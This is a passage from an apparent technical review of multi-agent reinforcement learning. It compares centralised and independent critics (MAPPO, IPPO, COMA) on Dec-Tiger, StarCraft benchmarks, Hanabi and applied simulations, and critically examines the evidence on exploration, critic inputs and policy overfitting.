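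The theorem about noise does not show that the centralised critic was at fault, because it concerns critics of $Q$. The pseudocode that Lyu and colleagues published in 2024 uses critics of $V$ and the one-step advantage. For the listen-twice policy, with exact critics and no discounting, the variance of this advantage at each step is:

| Step | Local critic | Joint-history critic |
|---|---|---|
| First listening | 0 | 507 |
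| Second listening | 374 | 733 |
| Opening a door | 2,373 | 1,507 |
| Total | 2,747 | 2,747 |

The totals are equal because the advantages in an episode add up to its return minus the expected return, whichever critic the team uses. With exact critics, the advantages at different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the return.

The critics differ in when chance affects the updates. If the agents hear the tiger on opposite sides at the first step, the joint-history critic's estimate immediately falls from −16 to −53, and the update makes both agents less likely to listen. A local critic uses only one agent's history, so the disagreement does not affect its updates until the doors open. The centralised critic therefore moves noise from the updates for opening to the updates for listening, which is consistent with its agents giving up listening. However, this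 calculation covers only one pair of policies, and the policies early in training were different.

### Whether independent learners explore better

Lyu and colleagues present the Dec-Tiger result under the heading "Hindering exploration". They report the team's return during training and its final behaviour, but not how often the agents listened at each stage, how random their choices remained or how many joint histories they reached. An agent that has stopped listening is no longer gathering information, but it may have stopped because it explored too little or because it tried listening often enough and found, correctly, that it lost points with the partner it had. Low returns alone do not show which of these happened.

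The proposed mechanism is still plausible. Noisy updates make an actor's action probabilities fluctuate, which lowers the value of any action that is rewarded only if the partner cooperates, but not the value of an action with a dependable reward. As the actor shifts towards the dependable action, it samples the risky one less often and has fewer chances to correct its estimate of that action's value. If two agents each try a risky action 5% of the time, they try it together only once in 400 attempts on average.

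Move Box is evidence against a general advantage for independent learners. Both history-based methods settled for the near goal and its 10 points, so local critics explored no better on this task. The payoffs alone do not explain this. If each agent chose a goal once and a mismatch earned nothing, the far goal would be the better choice whenever the partner chose it with a probability above 1 in 11. The longer journey is probably the difficulty, since both agents have to carry the box. If the far goal is five cells further and a disagreement on any move ends the attempt, the far goal is worth more only when the agents agree on at least 63% of their moves, which agents with nearly random policies will not do.

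The team whose critic received only the state did escape this poor habit and carried the box to the far goal. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the critic's bias or variance helped push the agents out of it. The noise that they think caused the failure in Dec-Tiger would then have helped in Move Box. Other researchers have used noise deliberately to encourage exploration. A simpler possibility is that a critic can learn the value of a box's position faster than the value of a whole history, so the far goal's reward would have influenced the actors sooner. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

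Testing the claim about exploration would require measuring exploration, and there are several ways to do that. Policy entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\log\pi(a\mid h)$, measures how random the actor's choices are. State coverage counts the states that an agent has visited at least once, and visit entropy measures how evenly it spreads its visits. Recent work with single agents shows that these measures can disagree:

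- In the grid worlds of *SUN* (2026), every method reached full coverage, but the evenness of their visits differed substantially.
- *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) studies the randomness of actions. Its method did not consistently spread visits over more states than a standard algorithm.
- In *CIG* (2026), one method had the highest or nearly the highest visit entropy in five of six comparisons but was among the least successful in all of them.

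State coverage is a poor measure of exploration in Dec-Tiger, because the task has only two hidden states, the tiger's two positions, and any team covers both within a few episodes. Counting the joint histories that the team reaches would be more useful. Policy entropy can also mislead, since an agent that always listens has a policy entropy of zero but gathers more information than one that opens doors at random. In addition, each agent can explore widely while the team repeats the same few combinations. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) rewards agents for exploring the joint observations, because bonuses for each agent's own entropy sometimes fail to produce coordinated behaviour.

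In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, policy entropy fell from 1.59 to 0.26 in five-agent MAPPO runs, equivalent to going from an even choice among 4.9 actions to one among 1.3. Other settings slowed the collapse, but learning still failed, and a larger entropy bonus outweighed the advantage. The paper's explanation is that the critic needs frequent updates and the actor needs few. IPPO also failed in this task, but the entropy figures are for MAPPO, so they don't show whether a centralised or an independent critic preserves more randomness.

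Independent learners can also converge prematurely on a poor policy. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) found that IPPO agents sharing a resource stopped taking any of it in most runs of one task. This happened at all four strengths of the entropy bonus, the largest 20 times the default. The agents' interests partly conflict in that task, so it is not a cooperative benchmark, but the result shows that a local critic does not always prevent premature convergence.

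*Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025) plots policy entropy on a cooperative navigation task, but the method it calls IPPO trains each actor with a centralised critic, so the results are not evidence about independent learners. None of these papers compares local and centralised critics on entropy or coverage. For now, the claim that independent learners explore better depends on differences in return, which could have other explanations.

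### Adding the state to the history

In 2024, Lyu and colleagues also compared critics that received the state, the joint history or both. To give a critic both, they concatenated the state with the history and changed nothing else, which makes this one of the cleaner tests of extra input.

The history-state critic had its clearest advantage in Predator and Prey. In the version Lyu and colleagues described in 2021, three predators chase a faster prey that follows a hand-written rule. The team earns 10 points when any predator touches the prey, and an episode lasts 25 steps. A predator sees teammates, prey and landmarks only within a certain radius, so it benefits from remembering where the prey was. The 2021 comparison of local and joint-history critics was nearly a tie. The history-state critic did better than critics that used only the state or only the history, especially late in training.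 Lyu and colleagues attribute this to values that are easier to learn, without the bias of a state-only critic. Since one predator can earn the reward, the result is better evidence for more accurate values than for better coordination.

On most other tasks, the three critics performed similarly. In Recycling, two agents can collect small items alone or large ones together, and each sees only its own battery level. The agents did not learn to collect the large items under any of the critics. An agent must infer from its own history whether its partner has enough charge, and attempting a large item alone earns nothing. Move Box has the same kind of trap, but in Recycling the state critic did not help the agents escape it.

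In *TANDEM*, Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026) used a single critic to produce two estimates at every step, one from the global state and one from only the information that an agent will have after training. The actor trains on the local estimate when the two agree on whether an action did better than expected, and the method brings back the global one when they disagree. They tested this on two simulated robot tasks and a wildfire task in which agents and fires come and go. Compared with six CTDE methods, it had the highest return in eight of nine setups, and its lead was largest where local information was poorest. Training also pulls the local estimate towards the global one, so their agreement does not independently confirm that either is right. The results suggest that a team may need global information only in some situations, but they measure return after training, not how widely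 the agents explored.

### What small tasks cannot settle

Most of these teams had two or three agents. With two agents, a joint history is only twice as long as a local one and the noise comes from a single teammate, so the experiments provide little evidence about how either problem grows with team size. Most of Lyu and colleagues' comparisons also used plain actor-critic updates without PPO's clipping, which might reduce the instability that hurt the centralised critics.

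Comparisons on small tasks can also be confounded. *Quantum Frog* (2026) compares two independent Q-learners with a MAPPO team in a two-player road-crossing game, and the MAPPO team succeeds more often. But the Q-learners each receive their own reward, while the MAPPO agents learn from a team reward. The Q-learners also observe the full state, so the centralised critic adds no hidden information. The difference in success could come from the learning algorithm or the reward, so the experiment does not show that the critic caused it.

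## Benchmark and applied comparisons of IPPO and MAPPO

Experiments with two or three agents can show why a critic fails, but not how often the failure matters in larger problems. To study that, researchers have mostly used SMAC, a benchmark of 14 cooperative tasks based on short battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019).

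### How SMAC works

A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI commands the other. The agents don't build bases or collect resources. A team wins by killing every enemy before time runs out, and researchers score a method by its win rate. During training, the agents share a reward for damage, kills and victory. Many map names list the forces, so 27m_vs_30m sets 27 marines against 30.

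Each unit observes the position, health, shield and type of every living unit within a distance of 9, as well as the nearby terrain and the last actions of visible teammates. It can shoot only at enemies within a distance of 6, so it sees every enemy it can hit. It cannot tell a teammate that is out of sight from a dead one. During training the simulator also provides a global state that covers every unit on the map and includes the time before each allied soldier can fire again.

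Winning takes coordination. Units do best when they concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time without wasting shots on one that is about to die. On the corridor map, six allied units must block a narrow passage so that 24 enemies cannot surround them.

### IPPO's early lead

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained IPPO for ten million steps on each map in 2020. They called its strong results surprising, because the field had concentrated on algorithms that exploit the global state. The left half of this table gives the median win rates they reported on three hard maps, in per cent. The right half gives the results that Yu and colleagues published a year later:

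| Map | Team and enemy | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues took MAPPO's 2020 figures from an anonymous benchmarking paper, so the IPPO and MAPPO columns may differ in code and tuning as well as in the critic. Papers can also use different versions of StarCraft II, and *AIR* (2024) warns that results from different versions are not always comparable.

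Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also made a more controlled comparison in their own code. Replacing IPPO's local critics with critics that received the full state gave much worse results on several hard maps. This rules out differences between laboratories as the explanation, but the global state also replaced each unit's own observation in the critic's input. The settings may also have favoured IPPO, since the researchers had tuned them for it map by map, using one or four passes over each batch and minibatches of 512 to 4,096.

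An ablation study removed parts of IPPO on six maps to find out why it worked. This version of IPPO clipped changes in the critic's estimates as well as changes in the policy. With both kinds of clipping removed, the algorithm is close to the independent actor-critic methods of 2017, and it did poorly on all six maps. Clipping the policy was essential, while clipping the critic helped only on some maps, including corridor.

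Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested whether clipping helps only by slowing learning. They lowered the learning rate of the unclipped method, but it still did not catch up with IPPO. They suggested that clipping prevents occasional disastrous updates that would disrupt every teammate's learning. This fits the theory of limited policy changes, though the experiment measured win rates, not the stability of the agents' environments. It also removed clipping only from the algorithm with local critics, so it does not show whether local critics need clipping more than centralised critics do. It does suggest that the local critics in early comparisons, such as those in the COMA paper, were used with a weaker algorithm than IPPO's.

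SMAC also seems to lack the trap that defeats independent learners in the Climb Game. In an appendix, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues show that IPPO does fall into this trap in a hunting game that penalises agents for failing to coordinate. IPPO's success in StarCraft therefore depends on the tasks as well as the algorithm.

### The same comparison with better tuning

Yu and colleagues ran IPPO and MAPPO in one codebase on 23 SMAC maps, with six runs of each. Their MAPPO critic received the global state and features specific to the unit it was evaluating. On the corridor map, MAPPO's win rate was 100%, compared with 0% in the 2020 figures. This gap between two versions of MAPPO is far larger than any between IPPO and MAPPO in the new results.

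Several training details had large effects. Performance fell when the algorithm made 15 passes over each batch of data instead of 5 or 10, and MAPPO failed on every selected map when it split each batch into four parts. Rescaling the critic's targets to a standard range often helped.

The handling of dead units also matters, mainly for centralised critics. When a unit dies, its own observation becomes zeros apart from its identifying number, but the global state still describes the continuing battle. The critic then has to estimate the value for a dead unit from an unusual mixture of inputs that makes up only about a fifth of its data. Yu and colleagues replaced this input with zeros and the identifying number, which made the critic more accurate and raised win rates. A MAPPO implementation could lose to IPPO because it lacks this change.

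Sharing weights between agents mattered even more. When each agent had its own actor and critic networks, MAPPO's win rate fell from 88.3% to 11.4% on 6h_vs_8z and from 90.6% to 13.0% on MMM2, another hard map. Both versions used centralised critics. Yu and colleagues' IPPO also shared weights on these maps, so its success does not show that agents could do as well if each learned only from its own data.

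With these details in place, the choice of critic made little difference on most maps. IPPO and MAPPO had the same median win rate on 14 of the 23 maps, and MAPPO led by less than four percentage points on eight others. The gap was large only on 27m_vs_30m, where the median win rate was 93.8% for MAPPO and 69.5% for IPPO.

The small leads mean little individually. On 6h_vs_8z, MAPPO led by 3.9 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 3.7 points for MAPPO and 33.3 for IPPO. If we treat the medians as means, the difference has a standard error of about 14 points with six runs of each algorithm. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 280 runs of each.

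MAPPO was never behind IPPO, but this holds only for the version in which Yu and colleagues removed duplicate features from the critic's input. A version that received the same information with the duplicates left in beat IPPO on six maps, lost on five and tied on twelve. Its largest loss was on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where it won 63.3% of games and IPPO won 82.8%.

MAPPO's lead on 27m_vs_30m is harder to dismiss because it appeared with both versions of the critic and, with the pruned input, was about five times its standard error. This map has the largest team in the benchmark, so much of the battle may be out of a unit's sight, and a critic that receives information about the whole battle could predict the outcome better. Two other maps have teams of 24 and 25 units and show no gap, but both algorithms won every game there, so no gap could have appeared.

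With ten runs on each of the three particle-world tasks, IPPO ended slightly below MAPPO on the speaker and listener task and on one in which each agent knows only the other's target and both must communicate. Overall, these results show that a well-built centralised critic seldom hurts PPO in these benchmarks and usually helps little.

### Hanabi and hidden cards

Hanabi gives a clearer advantage to the centralised critic. In this card game the players work together to build stacks of cards in ascending order, up to a perfect score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and can spend a limited supply of tokens to give a teammate a hint. Yu and colleagues trained teams for up to ten billion steps, with at least three runs per setting, and scored each team over 10,000 games:

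| Players | MAPPO, average run | IPPO, average run | MAPPO, best run | IPPO, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | 24.23 | 24.19 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 24.01 | 23.87 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 23.71 | 23.06 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 23.16 | 22.54 |

IPPO and MAPPO have nearly equal average scores with two players, but MAPPO's average is 2.29 points higher with five. The best five-player runs differ by only 0.62 points, so IPPO could learn to play nearly as well, but did so less reliably.

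MAPPO's critic receives everything the player sees, plus the player's own cards, which are hidden from the player. Suppose these cards are equally likely to be good, earning the team 6 more points, or bad, earning 2. The player is equally likely to give a hint, which adds 1 point, or discard a card, which adds nothing. A local critic does not receive the player's cards, so its baseline is 4.5, and the hint's estimated advantage is +2.5 when the cards are good and −1.5 when they are bad. A critic that receives the cards has a baseline of 6.5 when they are good and 2.5 when they are bad, so the hint's advantage is +0.5 in both cases.

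As in the partner game described earlier, the informed baseline removes the noise that the hidden cards add to the update, but not the noise from cards the player draws later. The player still never sees the hidden cards and must act on hints alone.

The gap may widen with more players because all the teammates see a player's hidden cards and act on them. With five players, four others act between a player's turns, and Yu and colleagues credited each action with the rewards from the whole round. Knowing what the teammates can see should therefore help the critic more in a larger game. Extra noise from more teammates could have the same effect, and the experiment does not separate the two. The hidden cards do not explain the widening by themselves, because under the usual rules each player holds five cards in a game for two or three people and only four in a larger one.

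### What SMACv2 showed about SMAC

Ties between IPPO and MAPPO on SMAC would be weak evidence about centralised critics if the global state gave the critic no useful information. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested how much the benchmark depends on observations by training actors that received only their own identifying number and the current time step. These actors cannot see the battle, so they can only learn a schedule of actions.

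With MAPPO, these blind policies did as well as ordinary ones on four of the maps, including 3s5z and 2s3z. They also won many games on 27m_vs_30m, though fewer than ordinary policies did. Ellis and colleagues then used QMIX, a method that combines the agents' separate action values into one team value, on the maps that blind MAPPO had not completely solved. Blind policies failed with both algorithms on only four maps: corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 5m_vs_6m.

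Blind policies can succeed because SMAC battles start with the same units in the same places and little afterwards is random, so a team can repeat a good sequence of moves. If each battle unfolds in much the same way, a critic can also estimate roughly where every unit is from the time step, and the global state adds little. Ellis and colleagues confirmed this by showing that a network given only the time step could predict QMIX's learned team values with a typical error below 12% of the average value on every map they tested except 5m_vs_6m.

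Three of the four exceptions are the hard maps on which IPPO first beat MAPPO, so the criticism is weaker there. Agents on these maps have to react to what they observe, but they may not need other agents' observations. Partial observability matters for coordination only when one agent sees something that another needs and cannot infer. This seldom happens in SMAC because units see further than they can shoot and usually start close together.

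Blind policies can win many battles on 27m_vs_30m, so the agents do not need much hidden information to act well there. MAPPO's lead on this map probably comes from easier training, perhaps through a better baseline, and not from a need to infer what distant units are doing.

SMACv2, the benchmark that Ellis and colleagues built in response, randomises unit types and starting positions in every battle and gives each type its own sight and attack ranges. Blind policies failed on every map. IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, and Ellis and colleagues concluded that MAPPO gains little from the central state. They used only three runs per map, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference on any single map, but the pattern held across maps with 5 to 20 allied units.

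Even SMACv2 does not guarantee that agents need one another's information, so Ellis and colleagues added a harder version. In it, the first ally to spot an enemy can keep observing it, but the others may never see it, even at close range. The agents also lose the game's automatic list of enemies within range, which would otherwise reveal where the hidden ones are. MAPPO came close to solving some of these battles when every unit could see every nearby enemy, but did badly when only the first to spot an enemy could see it. Ellis and colleagues tested MAPPO and QMIX this way, but not IPPO. A centralised critic should have its best chance of helping in this version, so comparing MAPPO with IPPO here would have been more informative than another tie elsewhere.

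### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of task. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 tasks, including particle worlds, Hanabi, simulated robots, a cooperative cooking game and SMAX, a faster re-creation of the StarCraft battles. They avoided several weaknesses of the older comparisons by tuning the settings for each task, training ten times and giving every agent its own networks. They mainly wanted to find out what the tasks require.

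For each task, Tessera and colleagues trained some actors with memory and others that used only the latest observation. Memory gave a reliable gain on 16 of the 37 tasks, including all 12 SMAX maps and all three particle worlds, but none of the 16 cooking tasks. Where memory does not help, the latest observation probably contains most of what an agent needs, and a local critic that receives the same observation may lose little. Some of the cooking tasks are fully observable, and Tessera and colleagues left MAPPO out of those because its critic would have received no additional information.

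Memory can be useful in a task even when adding it to an algorithm brings no gain. It gave no significant gain in Hanabi, although players should benefit from remembering earlier hints. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms' failure to use memory well. The SMAX result also complicates the case against SMAC, since a task in which a blind policy wins many games may still reward memory.

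They also measured whether one agent's private information helps to predict a teammate's next action beyond what the teammate's own history predicts, and detected this on 26 tasks. This is weak evidence that the agents used one another's private information. A separate actor chooses its action from its own history and independent chance, so once that history is known in full, a teammate's history cannot improve the prediction. The positive values must therefore come from shortened histories or estimation errors.

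*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 algorithms on fully cooperative tasks such as warehouse work, foraging and games that agents play from images. Many algorithms that had led on StarCraft or football did worse than standard ones on these tasks, which is a reason to doubt general conclusions drawn from SMAC. The comparison included MAPPO and other methods that use central information in training but left out IPPO, so it doesn't show whether a centralised or independent critic is better on these tasks.

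IPPO wins some direct comparisons on individual tasks, and MAPPO wins others. In *Coordination Matters*, a 2026 benchmark study, IPPO earned an average return of 18.53 on one four-agent task, with a spread of 12.70, while MAPPO earned 4.70, with a spread of 6.22. MAPPO's spread is larger than its average, which suggests that a few runs learned something useful while others learned almost nothing, so another set of runs could give a quite different gap.

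*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) reports a much higher final score for MAPPO (1.92 ± 0.87) than for IPPO (−23.19 ± 0.96) after 5,000 training episodes in one environment. It also reports the difference as 2.76 standard deviations. Since the gap is 25.11, that would imply a standard deviation of about 9, roughly ten times the printed spreads. The numbers agree if the spreads are standard errors from about 100 samples, which are more likely to be episodes than separately trained teams. The small spreads would then be little evidence of how much the scores vary between training runs.

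*MAPPO-LCR* (2025) uses many more runs, 50 per setting. It studies a public goods game, in which players on a grid decide whether to contribute to a common pot that the game multiplies and shares out. Cooperation took hold at the same multiplier with ordinary PPO and with MAPPO, but the results varied less between runs with MAPPO, a difference that a handful of runs could not have shown reliably. Each player benefits from keeping its own contribution, so the result may not apply to teams that share one reward.

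### Applied simulations

Researchers who apply these methods usually compare them in a simulator they build for their own problem. *CoRe-MARL* (Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues, 2026) simulates six relief centres that receive perishable supplies during a 20-day emergency. Each day, every centre decides how much to hand out locally, keep and send to each of the others. Shipments take one to four days, and bad roads cause delays and losses.

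Each centre observes its own stock, demand and deliveries, and how well every centre served its area the day before, but not the other centres' stocks or current demand. The reward depends on the worst-served centre, on the inequality between centres, and on whether the network meets at least 60% of demand. Chowdhury and colleagues gave MAPPO and IPPO the same actors, reward and optimiser settings, and changed only the critic. Each IPPO critic received 29 numbers about one centre's situation, while MAPPO's critic received 246, including every centre's observations and all shipments in transit.

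After 30,000 episodes, MAPPO's average return in training was −5.68 and IPPO's was −17.81. Chowdhury and colleagues then tested the trained actors on 20 new simulated emergencies and on a simulation of Hurricane Ian, which they based on power-cut records and aid registrations from six counties in Florida. They also tested two simple alternatives. In the first, no centre sends anything away. In the second, each centre serves its own area first and divides any surplus equally among the others:

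| Method | Demand met, new emergencies | Worst-served centre | Daily reward | Demand met, Hurricane Ian | Worst-served centre | Daily reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 66.9% | 23.7% | −0.58 | 72.6% | 27.6% | −0.38 |
| Equal shares of surplus | 69.8% | 34.2% | −0.19 | 74.9% | 41.9% | 0.07 |
| IPPO | 56.0% | 27.7% | −0.38 | 63.0% | 35.8% | 0.01 |
| MAPPO | 62.8% | 35.6% | −0.01 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 0.38 |

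MAPPO did better than IPPO on every measure, but both learned policies met less of the total demand than centres that never shared anything. This is partly because the reward puts the worst-served centre first. But IPPO also earned less reward than the equal-shares rule, which its actors had enough information to approximate. IPPO had therefore not learned this task well, so the experiment compares a fairly successful learner with an unsuccessful one.

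The critics' inputs probably contributed to the difference. The reward often depends on stock at a distant centre, which a local critic cannot observe, so the reward is hard for that critic to predict. But IPPO's critics also had no memory, although its actors did. The theory of imperfect memory suggests that a local critic with memory might have narrowed the gap by inferring more from past deliveries and service levels.

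The gap also depended on how the actors chose their actions. During training they sampled actions from their policies, and MAPPO led by about 0.67 a day, measured as the return divided by the discounted length of an episode. In the tests on new emergencies they acted deterministically, and MAPPO led by 0.37 a day. Much of IPPO's deficit in training may therefore have come from policies that were still noisy.

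Chowdhury and colleagues found that most of MAPPO's advantages over IPPO were statistically significant. They compared the final policies across the same 20 emergencies. This shows that one set of trained actors outperformed the other, but not how much either result would change if training were repeated with new random seeds.

A planning game gives a similar result, though the evidence is weaker. Gao (2025), in *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design*, trained three agents to place parks, houses and shops on a small board. Each agent balanced its own money and reputation against the quality of the whole area. The independent learners settled early on mediocre strategies, and their returns later declined. MAPPO learned faster and kept its gains, so Gao used it for the larger boards. The trained agents reached about 84% of the total return that a conventional search method found.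 Because the agents' interests partly conflict, as in the public goods game, each faces shifting opponents and may benefit more from a stable critic than agents that share one reward.

### Choosing what to report

Ellis and colleagues cite a survey which found that papers at leading conferences most often used a single benchmark, and they warn that researchers may also pick favourable maps within it. A paper could use Yu and colleagues' full results for the version of MAPPO that kept duplicate inputs to accurately report six StarCraft maps on which the centralised critic wins, or five on which the local critics win. The three maps that established IPPO's reputation were also a selection, although Schroeder de Witt and colleagues published results for many others.

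The choice of score can also affect the comparison. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) compares a new method with IPPO and MAPPO on the SMAX battles, using the probability that the new method does better on a randomly chosen map. Its probability of beating MAPPO is 0.94 when the score is the highest win rate at any point in training, and 0.86 when it is the final win rate. Its probability of beating IPPO is 1 in both cases. The highest win rate favours an algorithm that peaks and then declines, as Gao's independent learners did, so the two scores could rank IPPO and MAPPO differently.

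The "IPPO" in *Learning to Lead Themselves* trains its actors with centralised critics, so a reader who collected published scores by algorithm name would wrongly count its result as a success for independent learning. The paper also reports its 91% success rate in a particle world alongside QMIX's win rates on StarCraft maps, although the two numbers measure different tasks.

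## Experiments on critic inputs and policy overfitting

Most benchmark comparisons change several things at once, so they cannot show why a centralised critic failed. Experiments that change only the critic's input come closer. The researchers who ran them often blamed overfitting, a word that covers three different problems:

- A critic can fit inputs that do not matter, or accidents in its latest batch of data, and then predict new episodes badly.
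- An actor can fit accidents in the sampled advantages, such as reward that a teammate earned. This is policy overfitting.
- Agents can fit their training partners, learning habits that work only with those teammates.

Each of these problems needs a different test. An overfitted critic makes larger errors on new episodes than on its training data. Policy overfitting should fade as batches grow, because chance variation averages out. Overfitting to partners appears only when an agent plays with a teammate it did not train with. Most experiments compare only win rates, which any of the three problems could lower.

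### Four inputs for MAPPO's critic

Yu and colleagues gave MAPPO's critic four different inputs on SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark, and left the rest of the algorithm alone:

| Critic input | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenated observations | Every unit's observation, end to end | Poor, especially with many units |
| Environment's own state | One description of the whole battle, the same for every unit | Better, but weak on the harder maps |
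| State plus own observation | The same state, and what the unit under evaluation observes | Strong on nearly all maps |
| Pruned version | As above, without the features that appear twice | Strong, and better than the unpruned version on a few maps |

The concatenated local observations grow with the team and still omit anything that no unit can see. The environment's state is shorter, but it leaves out which unit the critic is evaluating, which moves and attacks that unit has available, and how far away the other units are. Vanilla MAPPO uses this state as its critic input and gives every agent the same advantage.

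The effect of pruning depended on how long the teams trained. These are median win rates in per cent over six runs, first with a smaller budget of experience and then with up to ten million steps:

| Map | Pruned, smaller budget | Unpruned, smaller budget | Pruned, full budget | Unpruned, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 75.0 | 18.8 | 84.4 | 63.3 |
| MMM2 | 51.6 | 28.1 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
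| 3s5z | 71.9 | 53.1 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 81.2 | 89.1 | 96.9 | 96.9 |

On the first three maps, the duplicated features slowed learning, and much of the gap closed with more training. This fits Amato's 2024 interpretation of the result, that a critic needs experience to learn which inputs it can ignore. However, the evidence is noisy. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the gap at the full budget is only about 1.3 times its standard error, and on 10m_vs_11m the unpruned critic was ahead early in training.

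Yu and colleagues suggest that a critic given only the environment's state does badly on hard maps because the state lacks important local information. But in SMAC the state determines nearly everything a unit observes, and all units share one reward. An exact critic would therefore give almost the same value with or without a unit's own observation, and would still give every living unit the same advantage. The local features probably help by making the value easier to learn. For example, they include a unit's distance to each enemy, which a critic with only the state must compute from map positions.

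Yu and colleagues replaced a dead unit's input with zeros plus its identifying number. Leaving out the number worsened results on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the team contains two types of unit. Dropping the data from dead units altogether also did worse.

Yu and colleagues' other experiments are less informative about whether the critic overfitted. Making too many passes over each batch was harmful, and the critic may have fitted its latest batch too closely. But the extra passes also trained the actors, and Yu and colleagues attribute the harm to the actors changing too much between batches.

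### State, history or both in COMA

Lyu and colleagues ran a similar test on COMA, the method of Foerster and colleagues. They gave its critic the state, the histories or both, and trained 20 teams with each critic on several SMAC maps. The critic given only the state did best on most maps.

The state critic's bias is probably small in SMAC, so it is more informative to compare it with the critic that received both the state and the history. That critic had all the information the state critic had, so its worse results must come from learning. Lyu and colleagues explain that a history contains a lot of redundant information, which a network needs time to learn to ignore. They did not measure the critics' errors on new episodes, so the extra input may have slowed the critic's learning without causing overfitting in the strict sense.

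This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that the state alone is too little on hard maps, because they added only the current observation, which is short and relevant, while Lyu and colleagues added whole histories. COMA also needs less extra input to distinguish agents, because it compares each agent's action with the alternatives. Two agents can therefore get different advantages even when the critic receives the same state for both.

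In *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) measured the critics' accuracy by comparing their predictions with estimates of the true values, obtained by simulating many continuations of the game. In their battle simulator, units see only a fan-shaped area in front of them, and bushes can hide enemies. They designed some scenarios to require global information and others to make it redundant. The centralised critic was more accurate than the local ones only in scenarios that need global information. With five runs per scenario, IPPO also won more often than MAPPO in three of the eight scenarios: crossfire, vsrangers and ambush.

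This measure favours the centralised critic if the simulated continuations start from the full game state. In the partner game described earlier, an exact local critic predicts 6 when the true value is 9 or 3, so its error is 3 even though it has learned perfectly. A centralised critic that still does no better than local critics has probably learned badly, so this result is the most direct evidence that unnecessary global inputs can harm a critic.

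### How an actor can fit a teammate's luck

Hu, Hu and Liao (2022), in *Policy Regularization via Noisy Advantage Values for Cooperative Multi-agent Actor-Critic methods*, blamed vanilla MAPPO's failures on the actors. The algorithm computes one advantage for the team and uses it to update every actor. Averaged over everything the teammates might have done, the team's advantage measures what agent $i$'s own action contributed:

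$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf a_{-i}\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})\big].$$

The algorithm uses the joint actions that occurred in the batch instead of computing this average, and with many agents a batch contains only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Hu and colleagues also point out that the critic's estimates are poor early in training.

They illustrate the problem with two agents who are far apart. Suppose agent 1 chooses between left and right with equal preferences of 0, which the softmax formula turns into probabilities of 0.50. It goes left. At the same moment agent 2, on the other side of the map, earns a reward that gives the team an advantage of +1. With a step size of 1, agent 1's preference for left rises by 0.5 and its preference for right falls by 0.5, so

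$$\pi_1(\text{left})=\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5}}=0.73.$$

Agent 1 has learned to go left because of something agent 2 did. Had it gone right, it would have learned to go right. Over many samples, agent 2 succeeds equally often whichever way agent 1 moves, so the updates cancel and agent 1's probability of going left stays at 0.50. This is an extreme case of the noise from teammates' actions that Lyu and colleagues analysed in 2021.

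A realistic batch falls between these extremes. With 100 samples that each push by 0.5 in one direction or the other, the average push has a standard deviation of 0.05, so one update moves the probability to about 0.52 or 0.48. These errors accumulate. After 100 such updates, the typical gap between the two preferences is about 1, which again gives one of the moves a probability of 0.73.

The drift does no direct harm in the example, because agent 1's move makes no difference. It can do harm if the same network weights control agent 1 when the direction matters, or if the actor becomes so predictable that it stops trying alternatives.

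### Two ways to add noise

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to disturb the advantages with random noise. They compare it with label smoothing in image classification, which stops a network from becoming too certain of its training labels. The simpler version, noisy-advantage MAPPO, works as follows:

1. At the start of training, draw one number $x^i$ for each agent from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
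2. Collect episodes with the current actors, compute the team's advantages with the centralised critic, and normalise them.
3. Give agent $i$ the advantage $A^i=(1-\alpha)A+\alpha x^i$, where $\alpha$ is about 0.05.
4. Update the critic as usual and the actors with their own $A^i$, then return to step 2.

The other version, noisy-value MAPPO, adds the noise to the critic's input:

1. At the start of training, draw a vector $\vec x^i$ of ten random numbers for each agent, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
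2. Collect episodes with the current actors.
3. For each agent, give the critic the global state followed by that agent's vector, which produces a separate value $v^i=V(s,\vec x^i)$.
4. Compute a separate advantage for each agent from its own $v^i$.
5. Train the critic to bring every $v^i$ closer to the observed return, update the actors with their own advantages, and return to step 2.

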